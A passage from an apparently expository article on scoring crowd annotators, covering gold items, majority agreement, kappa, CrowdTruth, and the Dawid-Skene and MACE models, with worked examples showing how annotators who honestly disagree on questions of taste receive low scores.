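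Very short tests are unreliable. In one example from Toloka, annotators lose access if they get fewer than 60% of gold items right after answering at least three. To pass after three items, they need at least two correct answers, which someone guessing on yes/no items would get half the time. Another Toloka example sets the limit at 75% and first checks it after seven gold items, so annotators need to get at least six of the seven right. Someone who is right 85% of the time would fail that first check about 28% of the time.

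Platforms repeat these checks as more answers come in. Repetition catches random clickers who were lucky at first, but also gives accurate annotators more chances to fail. Toloka points out that adding gold items also leaves less of the work for the items the buyer wants labelled.

### Gold answers on questions of taste

On Appen's platform, the buyer supplies the accepted answers. Appen's *Quality Management* says an annotator's answer "is checked against that of the job owner". This is no problem if the buyer took a factual answer from a reliable source. But if the buyer asks which of two poems is more moving and marks the first as correct, the gold answer records the buyer's taste, and the test measures how closely annotators share it.

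Feedback on gold items can make the filtering of dissent worse. Appen asks buyers to write a reason for each gold answer and shows it to annotators who get the item wrong. This corrects misunderstandings in factual tasks, but in taste-based tasks annotators learn from it which opinions will keep them in the job. Those who want to keep working may then give the buyer's answers instead of their own, so the filter can change the data without removing anyone.

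Buyers can accept more than one answer to a gold item. For a tweet that some people would call "Slightly Positive" and others "Highly Positive", Appen advises accepting both. This protects people who use the scale a little differently, but the buyer still decides which answers are reasonable. Appen also pauses a job if too many people miss and contest the gold items. The pause may expose a mistake that most annotators notice, but a few dissenters are unlikely to trigger it.

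A task that is largely about taste can still include factual gold items. Jin and colleagues describe a task of judging whether an image shows someone wearing fashionable clothes. Annotators may disagree about the clothes, but they should all answer "no" if the image contains no person. A buyer can use images without people as gold items and leave the fashion judgments unscored. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend unambiguous test questions with known answers as an additional way to find spammers.

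### Percentage match with the majority

If a buyer has no gold answers, the easiest score is the percentage of items on which an annotator gave the majority label. On Toloka, the buyer chooses how many matching answers count as a majority, for example three out of five. One of Toloka's sample rules bans annotators who have answered at least three items and matched the majority on fewer than 65% of them.

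The buyer should leave out the annotator's own vote when calculating the majority. Suppose three people click at random on yes/no items. If all three votes count, an annotator is outvoted only when the other two both choose the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Each annotator therefore matches the majority 75% of the time, which is above a 65% limit. If the buyer compares each person only with the other two, and skips items on which those two disagree, the expected score falls to 50%.

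Counting an annotator's own vote in the majority inflates their score less in larger groups, but five people clicking at random would still each match the majority 69% of the time. Leaving out the annotator's own vote corrects this inflation, but it also lowers honest dissenters' scores and doesn't settle whether the majority is a suitable standard.

Majority scores also arrive late, because Toloka calculates them only after an item has received all its planned answers. A fast spammer may have finished many items by then. Majority scores also work poorly for questions with many possible answers. Toloka describes a task in which annotators choose at least three categories out of twenty or report that an image didn't load. Careful people seldom choose exactly the same categories, so most of the items with a majority will be ones that everyone reported as not loading. Some of those reports may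 come from people rushing through the task.

Le and colleagues write that annotators may agree because the label is correct, but also because they share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way, or cheat together. Toloka advises against using majority scores for tasks with no correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?"

### Average pairwise kappa

Percentage match rewards people for giving common answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators, tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

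κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree. The expected share, *p*ₑ, is how often they would agree if each gave "yes" and "no" at the same overall rates but without regard to the items. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance agreement, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments.

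| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Ana: harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.84. By chance, they would both say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comments and both say "harmless" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A third annotator, Carl, answers "harmless" every time. He agrees with Ana on 80 comments, almost as many as Ben does. But the agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so his kappa with her is 0. His kappa with Ben is also 0.

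A buyer can score each annotator by averaging that person's kappa with every other annotator, the method Fleisig and colleagues tested. Ana and Ben each get (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, and Carl gets 0. Including Carl halves Ana's and Ben's scores, so a group with many spammers can make careful annotators look unreliable. If two people both answer "harmless" every time, their kappa is 0 divided by 0, so the buyer needs a separate rule for such pairs.

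An average near zero doesn't prove that someone is a spammer. Suppose Dina also marks 20 comments as harmful, but only four of them are among Ana's 20. She agrees with Ana on 68 comments, exactly the number expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. Dina may have read every comment and disagreed with Ana about which ones do harm.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of label quality, even when a task has correct answers. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter argue that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for high-quality labels. Annotators can make the same mistake, and a model of annotator competence can sometimes recover good labels from people who often disagree.

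### The CrowdTruth worker quality score

CrowdTruth is a set of measures designed to allow for ambiguous items. As Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, explain, the aim is to avoid mistaking careless work for ambiguity, and also to avoid blaming annotators for items that are unclear. An annotator's score is the product of two kinds of agreement:

Worker quality = worker-unit agreement × worker-worker agreement

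A worker is an annotator, and a unit is an item. Worker-unit agreement compares an annotator's answers with the combined answers of everyone else. Worker-worker agreement compares the annotator with every other annotator, one at a time, and averages the results. The two are multiplied, so an annotator needs to do well on both to get a high score.

The method represents each answer as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every option the annotator chose. It compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no option in common. For worker-unit agreement, it compares the annotator's list with the sum of the other annotators' lists for the same item.

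Each item also has a quality score, which is the average similarity between the labels from each pair of annotators. Items on which people disagree have lower quality scores and count for less when the method averages an annotator's results. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item with 20 annotators. If 19 choose one answer and one chooses another, the dissenter receives a large penalty, but the penalty is smaller when the answers are evenly split.

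The figures below show how this works for yes/no items with 20 annotators, before the method has adjusted anyone's weight.

| Split | Weight of the item | Similarity to the others' answers, minority side | Similarity to the others' answers, majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 to 5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 10 to 10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the 15 to 5 split, for example, 15 people disagree with a person in the minority and 4 agree, so the similarity is 4 / √(15² + 4²) = 0.26. The weight of 0.61 is the share of pairs who agree, 115 out of 190.

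Yes/no questions limit how much ambiguity can lower an item's weight. Even an evenly split item has a weight of 0.47, about half that of an item with one dissenter. If there were ten possible answers and two annotators chose each, the weight would fall to 0.05.

The discount also depends on having clearer items for comparison. If every item in a job splits 15 to 5, all the items have the same weight, and the weights cancel out of the average. Suppose the same five people are always in the minority. Each of them has a worker-unit agreement of 0.26 and agrees with four of the other 19 people, so their worker quality score is 0.26 × 4/19, or about 0.05. People in the majority score about 0.69.

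The method then repeats the calculation, using these scores as weights, until the results settle. In the second round, agreement among the five dissenters counts for very little because they all have low scores. Their scores fall to about 0.005, while the majority's rise to about 0.92. These figures leave out a further weight that CrowdTruth gives to each answer option. Repeating the calculation helps if the five are careless, because it stops them from making clear items look ambiguous, but if they are honest, it makes a stable difference of opinion look like poor work.

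Dumitrache and colleagues say that worker-worker agreement can help identify "communities of thought". A buyer who wants to find such groups should look at the agreement between each pair of workers, since the average gives a low score to anyone in a small community.

### Predicting disagreement on factual images

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) wanted to save labelling work for self-driving cars. They used the majority label as their standard for factual questions about street images, and tried to predict when an annotator's answer would differ from it, so that a platform could cancel that task before the annotator did it.

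Their main dataset contained 32,741 image sections cut from pictures of European streets. For each section, annotators answered six questions, such as whether the object was a human being, on a bicycle or on a poster. They had detailed guidelines and could answer "yes", "no" or "can't solve". In January 2023, 94 annotators gave just over a million answers. Each question about an image section received between five and twelve answers. About 4% of all answers differed from the majority label or were "can't solve".

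The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the risk of disagreement from the annotator's record, the ambiguity of the image and the type of question. Knowing the image improved the predictions more than knowing the annotator, so unclear images caused much of the disagreement. Working for long periods without a break caused some of it too, but the researchers left this factor out of the model they used to cancel work.

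They then replayed the recorded answers to see what would have happened if the platform had cancelled the risky ones. The simulation kept every answer for the first 36 hours. After that, it updated the model at regular intervals and could cancel an answer only if both the annotator and the question were already in the model's data. The question also needed answers from at least three people, with no more than about a fifth of them in the minority. If there were only three or four answers, they had to be unanimous. This rule protected answers to questions on which people had already disagreed.

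With hourly updates, the simulation cancelled up to 35% of the answers, saving about 92 hours of work, and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. At a more cautious setting, it cancelled 22% and saved about 58 hours. Using the predictions to choose which answers to cancel preserved the majority labels better than cancelling the same number at random.

The savings reduced some annotators' work more than others'. At the 35% setting, nine of the 87 people in this part of the analysis lost more than half their work after the first 36 hours, though nobody lost all of it. This could greatly reduce the income of people paid by the item.

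Liao and colleagues measured success by whether the majority label stayed the same, so their results don't show that the labels became more accurate. If most annotators had mistaken a statue for a person, the shorter process would usually have kept the mistake. The results also come from replaying old data, and annotators might behave differently if a platform were cancelling their work. But the answers to the questions didn't depend on taste. The rule also cancelled work only where earlier answers nearly all agreed, so one more dissenting answer would rarely have changed the label.

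The researchers acknowledge that a minority answer can still contain useful information. In a task that depends on taste, the same method would stop people from answering when the model predicted they would disagree. Their answers would never be collected, so a buyer could not go back to them, as a buyer who filters finished work can.

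## Estimating competence with the Dawid-Skene and MACE models

A buyer without gold items needs the correct answers to judge the annotators, but those answers are easier to work out if the buyer already knows which annotators are accurate. The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gets around this circularity by alternately estimating the answers and the annotators' accuracy. Researchers still use it for factual tasks. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, used it to combine its annotators' votes.

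### A hidden label and a table of errors

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes, though some later models allow for several. It also gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true label. For an annotator who marks comments as harmful whenever she is in doubt, the matrix would show how often she marks harmless comments as harmful.

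| True label | She answers "harmful" | She answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | 30% | 70% |

When the annotator answers "harmless", she is probably right, because she gives that answer 14 times as often for harmless comments as for harmful ones. Her "harmful" answers are weaker evidence, because she gives them only about three times as often for harmful comments as for harmless ones. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

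The model's third assumption is that annotators err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one person's answer gives no information about another's, so the model can multiply the annotators' probabilities together.

In the formulas below, π(*k*) is the share of items whose true label is *k*, *y*ᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s answer to item *i*, and *c*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the entry in annotator *j*'s confusion matrix for answering *l* when the truth is *k*. The method is called expectation-maximization, or EM, after its two steps. The E-step estimates how likely each label is for each item:

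*q*ᵢ(*k*) = π(*k*) × Πⱼ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible labels

The symbol Π means that the terms for everyone who labelled the item are multiplied together. The result is a probability for each label, so an item can count as 80% "harmful" and 20% "harmless". The M-step then uses these probabilities to update the confusion matrices and the label shares:

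*c*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) = (sum of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over the items that *j* labelled *l*) / (sum of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all the items that *j* labelled)

π(*k*) = average of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all items

The M-step estimates how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label. Because the true labels are unknown, it divides each answer among the possible labels according to their probabilities. An answer on a comment that is 80% likely to be harmful adds 0.8 to the annotator's record on harmful comments and 0.2 to the record on harmless ones.

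### One round on six items

Suppose annotators A, B and C label six items, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Item | A | B | C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each annotator has the same accuracy on both labels, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the one-coin model. It also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common.

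The majority labels are the first guess. A and B match all six, and C matches three. Adding one right and one wrong answer to each count gives A and B an accuracy of 7/8, or 0.875, and C an accuracy of 4/8, or 0.5. Without this addition, A and B would have an accuracy of exactly 1 after only six items. The model would then fail the first time they disagreed, because both possible labels would have probability zero.

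The E-step now recalculates the label probabilities for each item. For item 3, "yes" gets 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.383, and "no" gets 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.008. Dividing 0.383 by the total makes "yes" 98% likely. C's answer contributes 0.5 to both products, so it doesn't affect the result. The majority labels on the other five items also get a probability of 98% in the same way.

In the next M-step, A and B each get credit for 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 correct answers, and their accuracy falls slightly to 0.86. It eventually settles at about 0.85, while C stays at 0.5.

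The full model gives the same result for C. If the majority labels are right, C answered "yes" to one of the three "yes" items and to one of the three "no" items, so C's answers don't depend on the truth. But the table would look the same if only B and C had read the items and A had copied every answer from B, so the calculation can't rule that out.

### How a correct dissenter can win

On a factual task, the method can favor an annotator who is right when most are wrong. Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "yes" to a question, two with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "no", and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the annotators err independently and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.8.

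- "Yes" gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- "No" gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability of "yes" is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although a majority vote would choose "no". Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would all have to answer "no" to outweigh her.

Her own score benefits too. Majority scoring would count this answer as a mistake, but the M-step counts it as 0.8 of a correct answer and gives the two people who outvoted her only 0.2 each.

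Without gold items, however, the model estimates her 0.9 from the other items, on which she mostly gave the answers that it inferred. Her estimate therefore stays high if she dissents occasionally, but not if she dissents on most of the job. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that, in ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, the model treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence.

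Confusion matrices can also overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators assign an item to category 1, and a third assigns it to category 2.

| | Chance of this answer if the truth is 1 | Chance of this answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second annotator answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
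| Third annotator answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column together, and then by the category's share, gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so category 2 is 89% likely. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but it would still be 66% likely if the two categories were equally common.

A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much the full matrix can help. The simulated annotators missed true matches more often than they reported false ones. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct answers, while majority vote and a vote weighted by each annotator's overall reliability both recovered 79.4%. Two of the twelve simulated annotators were adversarial, which also favoured Dawid-Skene. In a population with no adversaries and the same error rates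 for both labels, its lead was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

### MACE and the chance of guessing

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, replaces the confusion matrix with a simpler account of how people make mistakes. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that the labels arise as follows:

1. Each item has a true label, and every option is equally likely to be it.
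2. For each answer, annotator *j* does the task with probability θⱼ and spams with probability 1 − θⱼ.
3. An annotator who does the task gives the true label.
4. An annotator who spams draws an answer from a personal distribution, ξⱼ, without regard to the item. One person's distribution may be "always no", and another's may be half "yes" and half "no".

An annotator can therefore give a correct answer by doing the task or by luck. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the answer and *t* is a possible true label, the probability of the answer is

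θⱼ × [*a*ᵢⱼ = *t*] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(*a*ᵢⱼ)

where the square bracket is 1 if the answer equals *t* and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of the whole dataset multiplies these terms over the annotators of each item, averages over the *K* possible true labels, and multiplies over the items:

P(all answers) = Πᵢ Σₜ (1/*K*) × Πⱼ (θⱼ × [*a*ᵢⱼ = *t*] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(*a*ᵢⱼ))

Training adjusts θ and ξ to maximize the probability of the observed answers. In the EM version, Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the best result.

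The researchers also tried a version with priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the data can override. A Beta prior with both settings at 0.5 favours values of θ near 0 or 1, expressing the belief that almost everyone either tries to get the right answer or doesn't care. A Dirichlet prior with every setting at 10 pulls each spamming distribution towards giving all the answers equal probability. They fitted this version with variational Bayes, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one.

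The estimated θ is the annotator's competence score. It is lower than accuracy because it excludes answers that are correct by chance. An annotator with a θ of 0.7 who chooses "yes" and "no" equally often when spamming is right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time.

MACE is built on the assumption that anyone who tries always gets the right answer, so it attributes every wrong answer to spamming. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but chose it to keep the model simple enough to learn from data of unknown quality. Someone who misunderstood the question or found the items hard can therefore get a low θ, so a low θ doesn't show that an annotator was lazy.

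### What these scores catch that agreement misses

If 20 of 100 comments are harmful, an annotator who always answers "harmless" is right about the other 80. If his θ were 0.5, he would recognize each harmful comment half the time and have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20. If his θ were 0 and his habit were to always answer "harmless", he would produce exactly this record. MACE can therefore give him a score near zero even though he agrees with almost everyone most of the time.

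*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a similar measure for yes/no tasks. Its spammer score is (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², where sensitivity is the share of true "yes" items an annotator labels correctly and specificity is the same share for true "no" items. A low score indicates a spammer, and a perfect annotator gets 1. In MACE, θ equals sensitivity + specificity − 1 on yes/no items, so the spammer score is θ² for anyone who does at least as well as chance. The table below assumes that 20% of comments are harmful, the true labels are known, and no priors are used.

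| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | MACE θ | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Says "harmful" when in doubt | 100% | 60% | 68% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Always says "harmless" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the scale backwards | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.64 |

Both scores correctly rank the person who says "harmful" when in doubt above the one who never reads anything, even though the first is less accurate. The scores differ on the person who reads the scale backwards. Dawid-Skene can learn to reverse that person's answers, so Raykar and Yu don't count such people as spammers. MACE can't represent someone who is reliably wrong, so that person's θ falls to zero and the information in their answers is lost.

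Another model, GLAD, accounts for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an α of 2 is right 88% of the time if β is 1, but only 55% of the time if β is 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers her estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one. GLAD needs more data because it must estimate a difficulty for every item. Hovy and colleagues report that MACE matched the accuracy of an earlier model with item difficulty on a task where they could compare the two.

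### Evidence from tasks with correct answers

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the Mechanical Turk tasks from the 2008 study by Snow and colleagues. They used the expert labels to calculate each annotator's true accuracy, then measured how closely different scores correlated with it. A correlation of 1 would mean a score followed true accuracy exactly.

| Score | Does one sentence follow from another? (800 items, 164 annotators) | Which event came first? (462 items, 76 annotators) | Meaning of "president" (177 items, 34 annotators) |
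|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE without priors | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE with priors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MACE with priors tracked accuracy best on all three tasks. Kappa did badly on "president" because nearly everyone correctly gave the same few answers, which kappa treats as agreement by chance. The priors also mattered most on that task, which suggests that a competence score can depend heavily on the model's settings when annotators hardly differ.

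The labels improved much less. Compared with majority vote, MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on the sentence task and from 93% to 94% on the order of events, and it matched the majority's 99% on "president". Majority vote was already accurate because each item had about ten answers and most annotators were careful. A model could therefore help a lot with ranking annotators, but it may add little for a buyer who needs only labels.

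Accuracy on the sentence task rose to 96% when MACE with priors left out the 10% of items with the least certain labels, and to 98% when it left out 25%. This can help make an answer key, but it removes the items annotators found hardest to agree on.

Hovy and colleagues also simulated much worse crowds. Of 20 simulated annotators, between zero and ten were good, meaning right 95% of the time. The rest either clicked at random or always chose the first label. MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority vote to recover the correct answers. Spammers who always chose the same label were harder to handle than random ones. When most of the crowd was bad, the version with priors did worse than the one without, because the priors were set for a better crowd.

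The researchers also warn against removing annotators to raise agreement. Removing the person who disagrees most always raises the agreement figure, so a buyer can't use that figure to decide when to stop and could continue until only one annotator is left.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on the same three datasets and a harder one from the online game Phrase Detectives. Players decided, for example, whether a phrase in a text introduced something new or referred to something already mentioned. The game data contained 43,161 labels from 294 players for 5,892 phrases. Majority vote was right on 88% of phrases, MACE on 93% and Dawid-Skene on 94%. A model that assumed all players were equally able was right on 87%.

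The game also provided unusually good information about the players, because seven had confessed to spamming and 19 were known to be good, established players. The median accuracy was 55% among the spammers and 89% among the good players, but some spammers reached about 74%, mostly by always choosing the most common category, and some good players fell to about 59%. An accuracy cut-off between 59% and 74% would keep some spammers and remove some good players.

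Paun and colleagues examined one player from each list. The confessed spammer called nearly everything new and got a MACE competence score of 0.00. The good player got 0.92, despite mislabelling 21% of one category as new. Among the 19 good players, accuracy estimated from majority labels correlated with true accuracy at only 0.65, compared with 0.98 for MACE and 0.99 for Dawid-Skene. The groups are small, but the result suggests that majority scores are especially poor at ranking honest annotators, even when the task has correct answers.

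Passonneau and Carpenter applied Dawid-Skene to a larger task in which people chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They used about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words and collected 20 to 25 labels for most sentences. They recruited 228 annotators from Mechanical Turk, admitting only those with a 98% approval rating and at least 20,000 completed tasks. Trained students had already labelled sentences for the same words, and their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.5 on 20 of the words.

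For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a label with probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of the sentences. It also found useful patterns in annotators' mistakes. For example, when one annotator chose the first sense of "help", the right answer was often the sixth. The labels cost about $0.33 each, compared with $0.70 for the students'.

This is good evidence that labels can be useful even when agreement is low. The 0.99 figures are harder to interpret, because they are the model's own estimates and assume that annotators make errors independently. If 25 independent annotators are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no item, a vote of 16 to 9 makes the majority label more than 99% certain. That certainty is exaggerated if some of the annotators share a misunderstanding.

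A dictionary can also create an artificial distinction between correct and incorrect labels. In 19% of the sentences for "meet", the trained annotator chose the sense of meeting a need, while the largest group of Mechanical Turk annotators chose the sense of satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary removed the sense the Mechanical Turk group had chosen. A model that must choose one hidden label for each sentence can't represent the overlap between two senses.

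### Shared errors and tight groups

Like Condorcet's theorem, the model assumes that errors are independent, which is often false. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project to find names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call the assumption "debatable" in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, but note that the model has proved very useful in practice.

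Shared errors make the model count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 answers "yes", and three accounts, each with an accuracy of 0.7, answer "no". If the accounts belong to different people who work separately, "no" is 76% likely. If one person controls all three and copies the same answer into each, they should count as one vote, and "yes" is 63% likely.

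Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding more annotators doesn't always solve this problem. They study language models used as judges, which may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. In one of their cases, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes the judges choose the wrong answer together. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as strong evidence and keeps making errors however many judges it has, but one that also accounts for how tightly the votes cluster can become almost perfectly accurate. The proof concerns an idealized pattern of dependence, though they also report better results than the classical methods on three real datasets.

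Estimating annotators' accuracy from the same answers can make things worse, because people who always agree raise one another's scores. Suppose a job has many yes/no items, with the two answers equally common. Four annotators work separately and are each right 70% of the time. Three more accounts belong to one person, who picks answers at random and copies them into all three. The four independent annotators outnumber the three accounts, but they often disagree with one another.

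The three accounts need only one more vote for a majority, so they lose only when all four other annotators oppose them, which happens on about 12% of items. Starting from the majority labels, the method therefore estimates an accuracy of about 0.88 for each of the three accounts and about 0.62 for each of the four independent annotators. In the next E-step, the three accounts outweigh the other four even when those four are unanimous. The inferred labels soon match the copied answers, and the estimated accuracy approaches 1 for the three accounts and falls to about 0.5 for the independent annotators.

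The final labels are right on only half the items, whereas majority vote would have been right on about 62%. The problem isn't visible in the model's competence estimates, which show three excellent annotators and four useless ones. If the four independent annotators had been right 90% of the time, they would have agreed often enough to outweigh the other three. A minority whose members agree closely with each other is therefore most dangerous when the other annotators are honest but the items are hard.

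### Reversed labels and short records

Dawid-Skene can also find a solution in which the labels are swapped, which statisticians call label switching. If every inferred "yes" in the six-item example became "no" and every "no" became "yes", A and B would have an accuracy of 0.125 instead of 0.875, and the model would fit the recorded answers equally well. Starting from the majority answers usually avoids this, because the method then begins with the version in which most annotators are right. But if most annotators have read the scale backwards, starting from the majority leads to the wrong version.

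A few gold items can resolve label switching. Paun and colleagues used a small random sample, for example five gold items per category, to choose the naming that best matched the known answers. *VGGSounder* fixed the labels of its gold items and used annotators' errors on them as the starting point. It also gave its experts the equivalent of 50 correct answers in advance, so their votes counted heavily from the first round. MACE is less vulnerable to label switching because an annotator with a high θ has to give the true label and can't be reliably wrong.

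A related weakness of EM is that it may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore advise choosing the starting values carefully. A buyer can run the method from several starting points and check whether the same annotators get low scores each time.

Competence estimates are less reliable for annotators who have labelled few items. In the Phrase Detectives data, half the players had labelled 13 phrases or fewer. Even if the correct answers are known, someone who gets 10 out of 13 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 50% to 92%. With four categories, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 12 numbers for each person, and MACE four. Many people will have seen some categories only once or not at all.

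One remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates how annotators typically perform and pulls its estimates for those with few annotations towards that. The hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene did well on the three Mechanical Turk datasets, where most annotators were skilled. On Phrase Detectives it was right on only 89% of phrases, compared with 94% for the ordinary version. Paun and colleagues explain that a few very good players had made most of the annotations and many others were much weaker, so a single typical player described neither group well.

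A buyer can also plan for this when assigning the work. The model can compare two annotators directly only if they have labelled some of the same items. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues suggest distributing items so that every pair of annotators shares a certain number. Any reliable annotator will then have items in common with everyone else, even if the buyer doesn't know in advance who is reliable.

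## Why honest dissenters get low scores on questions of taste

Majority scores and competence models score an annotator by how well her answers fit everyone else's. On a question of taste, the fit depends partly on how many of the others share her taste. *ARTICLE* (2024), a paper on estimating annotators' reliability, describes a hypothetical case in which people from two countries label texts about a war. If nearly all the annotators come from one country, answers from the other will look like outliers, and a check that removes outliers will remove that country's view of the war.

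### Seventy annotators against thirty

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 annotators answer yes/no questions about whether jokes are offensive. Seventy have taste A and 30 have taste B. The two groups disagree on 40% of the jokes (the contested items) and agree on the rest. Each annotator reports their own view 95% of the time and gives the opposite answer by mistake the other 5%. Real annotators don't fall into two uniform groups, but in this example both groups are equally careful, so any difference in their scores must come from taste.

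If all 100 people label every joke, about 68 of them give A's answer on a contested item (95% of group A, plus the 5% of group B who slip). A's answer therefore becomes the majority label practically every time. Members of group A match the majority on 95% of all jokes. Members of group B match it on 95% of the uncontested jokes, but on contested ones they match it only when they slip:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

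More generally, let *a* be the chance that an annotator reports her own view, and *c* the share of items on which the other group outvotes hers. Her expected agreement with the majority is

agreement = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*c* = *a* − *c*(2*a* − 1)

| Share of items contested | Group A's agreement | Group B's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 95% | 77% |
| 28% | 95% | 70% |
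| 40% | 95% | 59% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |

With a pass mark of 70%, group B passes easily if 10% of the items are contested, but fails once the share exceeds about 28%. Buyers do use pass marks at this level. *VIRATrustData* (2022) had people label conversations with a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines for signs of trust, and removed anyone who failed more than 30% of the hidden test questions. The formula applies to such a test if its accepted answers follow the majority's taste.

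When half the items are contested, members of group B score 50%, the same as someone who clicks at random. This is true for any value of *a*, so taking more care doesn't help them. When 40% are contested, a member of group B who makes no mistakes scores 60%, while someone in group A who reads half the jokes and clicks at random through the rest scores above 72%. A buyer with a 70% pass mark would therefore drop the careful annotator and keep the one who skipped half the jokes.

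Group B's size doesn't appear in the formula, so five dissenters would score the same as 30, as long as they lose the vote on every contested item. With fewer answers per item, a minority sometimes wins by luck. If the buyer compares each annotator with five others drawn at random, group B's view wins on about 19% of contested jokes. Group B's agreement rate rises to 66%, still too low to pass, and group A's falls to 88%.

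The size of group B does matter if the buyer scores annotators by their average kappa with everyone else. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, members of group A average 0.61 and members of group B average 0.35. Group B's average is that high because each member agrees well with the 29 others who share their taste. A random clicker would average 0, so kappa separates group B from spammers better than the majority score does. But if group B had only ten members, their average would fall to 0.22. The *VIRATrustData* researchers discarded the work of anyone below 0.35. With 30 members, group B's average would be almost exactly at that cutoff, so chance would decide which members stayed.

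### How the competence models score group B

In this example, a competence model infers labels that follow group A, so members of group B again appear to be right 59% of the time. If spammers choose "yes" and "no" equally often, MACE's θ is twice the accuracy, minus 1. This gives 0.90 for group A, 0.18 for group B and 0 for a random clicker. Under the model, a θ of 0.18 means that a member of group B was spamming on 82% of the jokes, although she read all of them.

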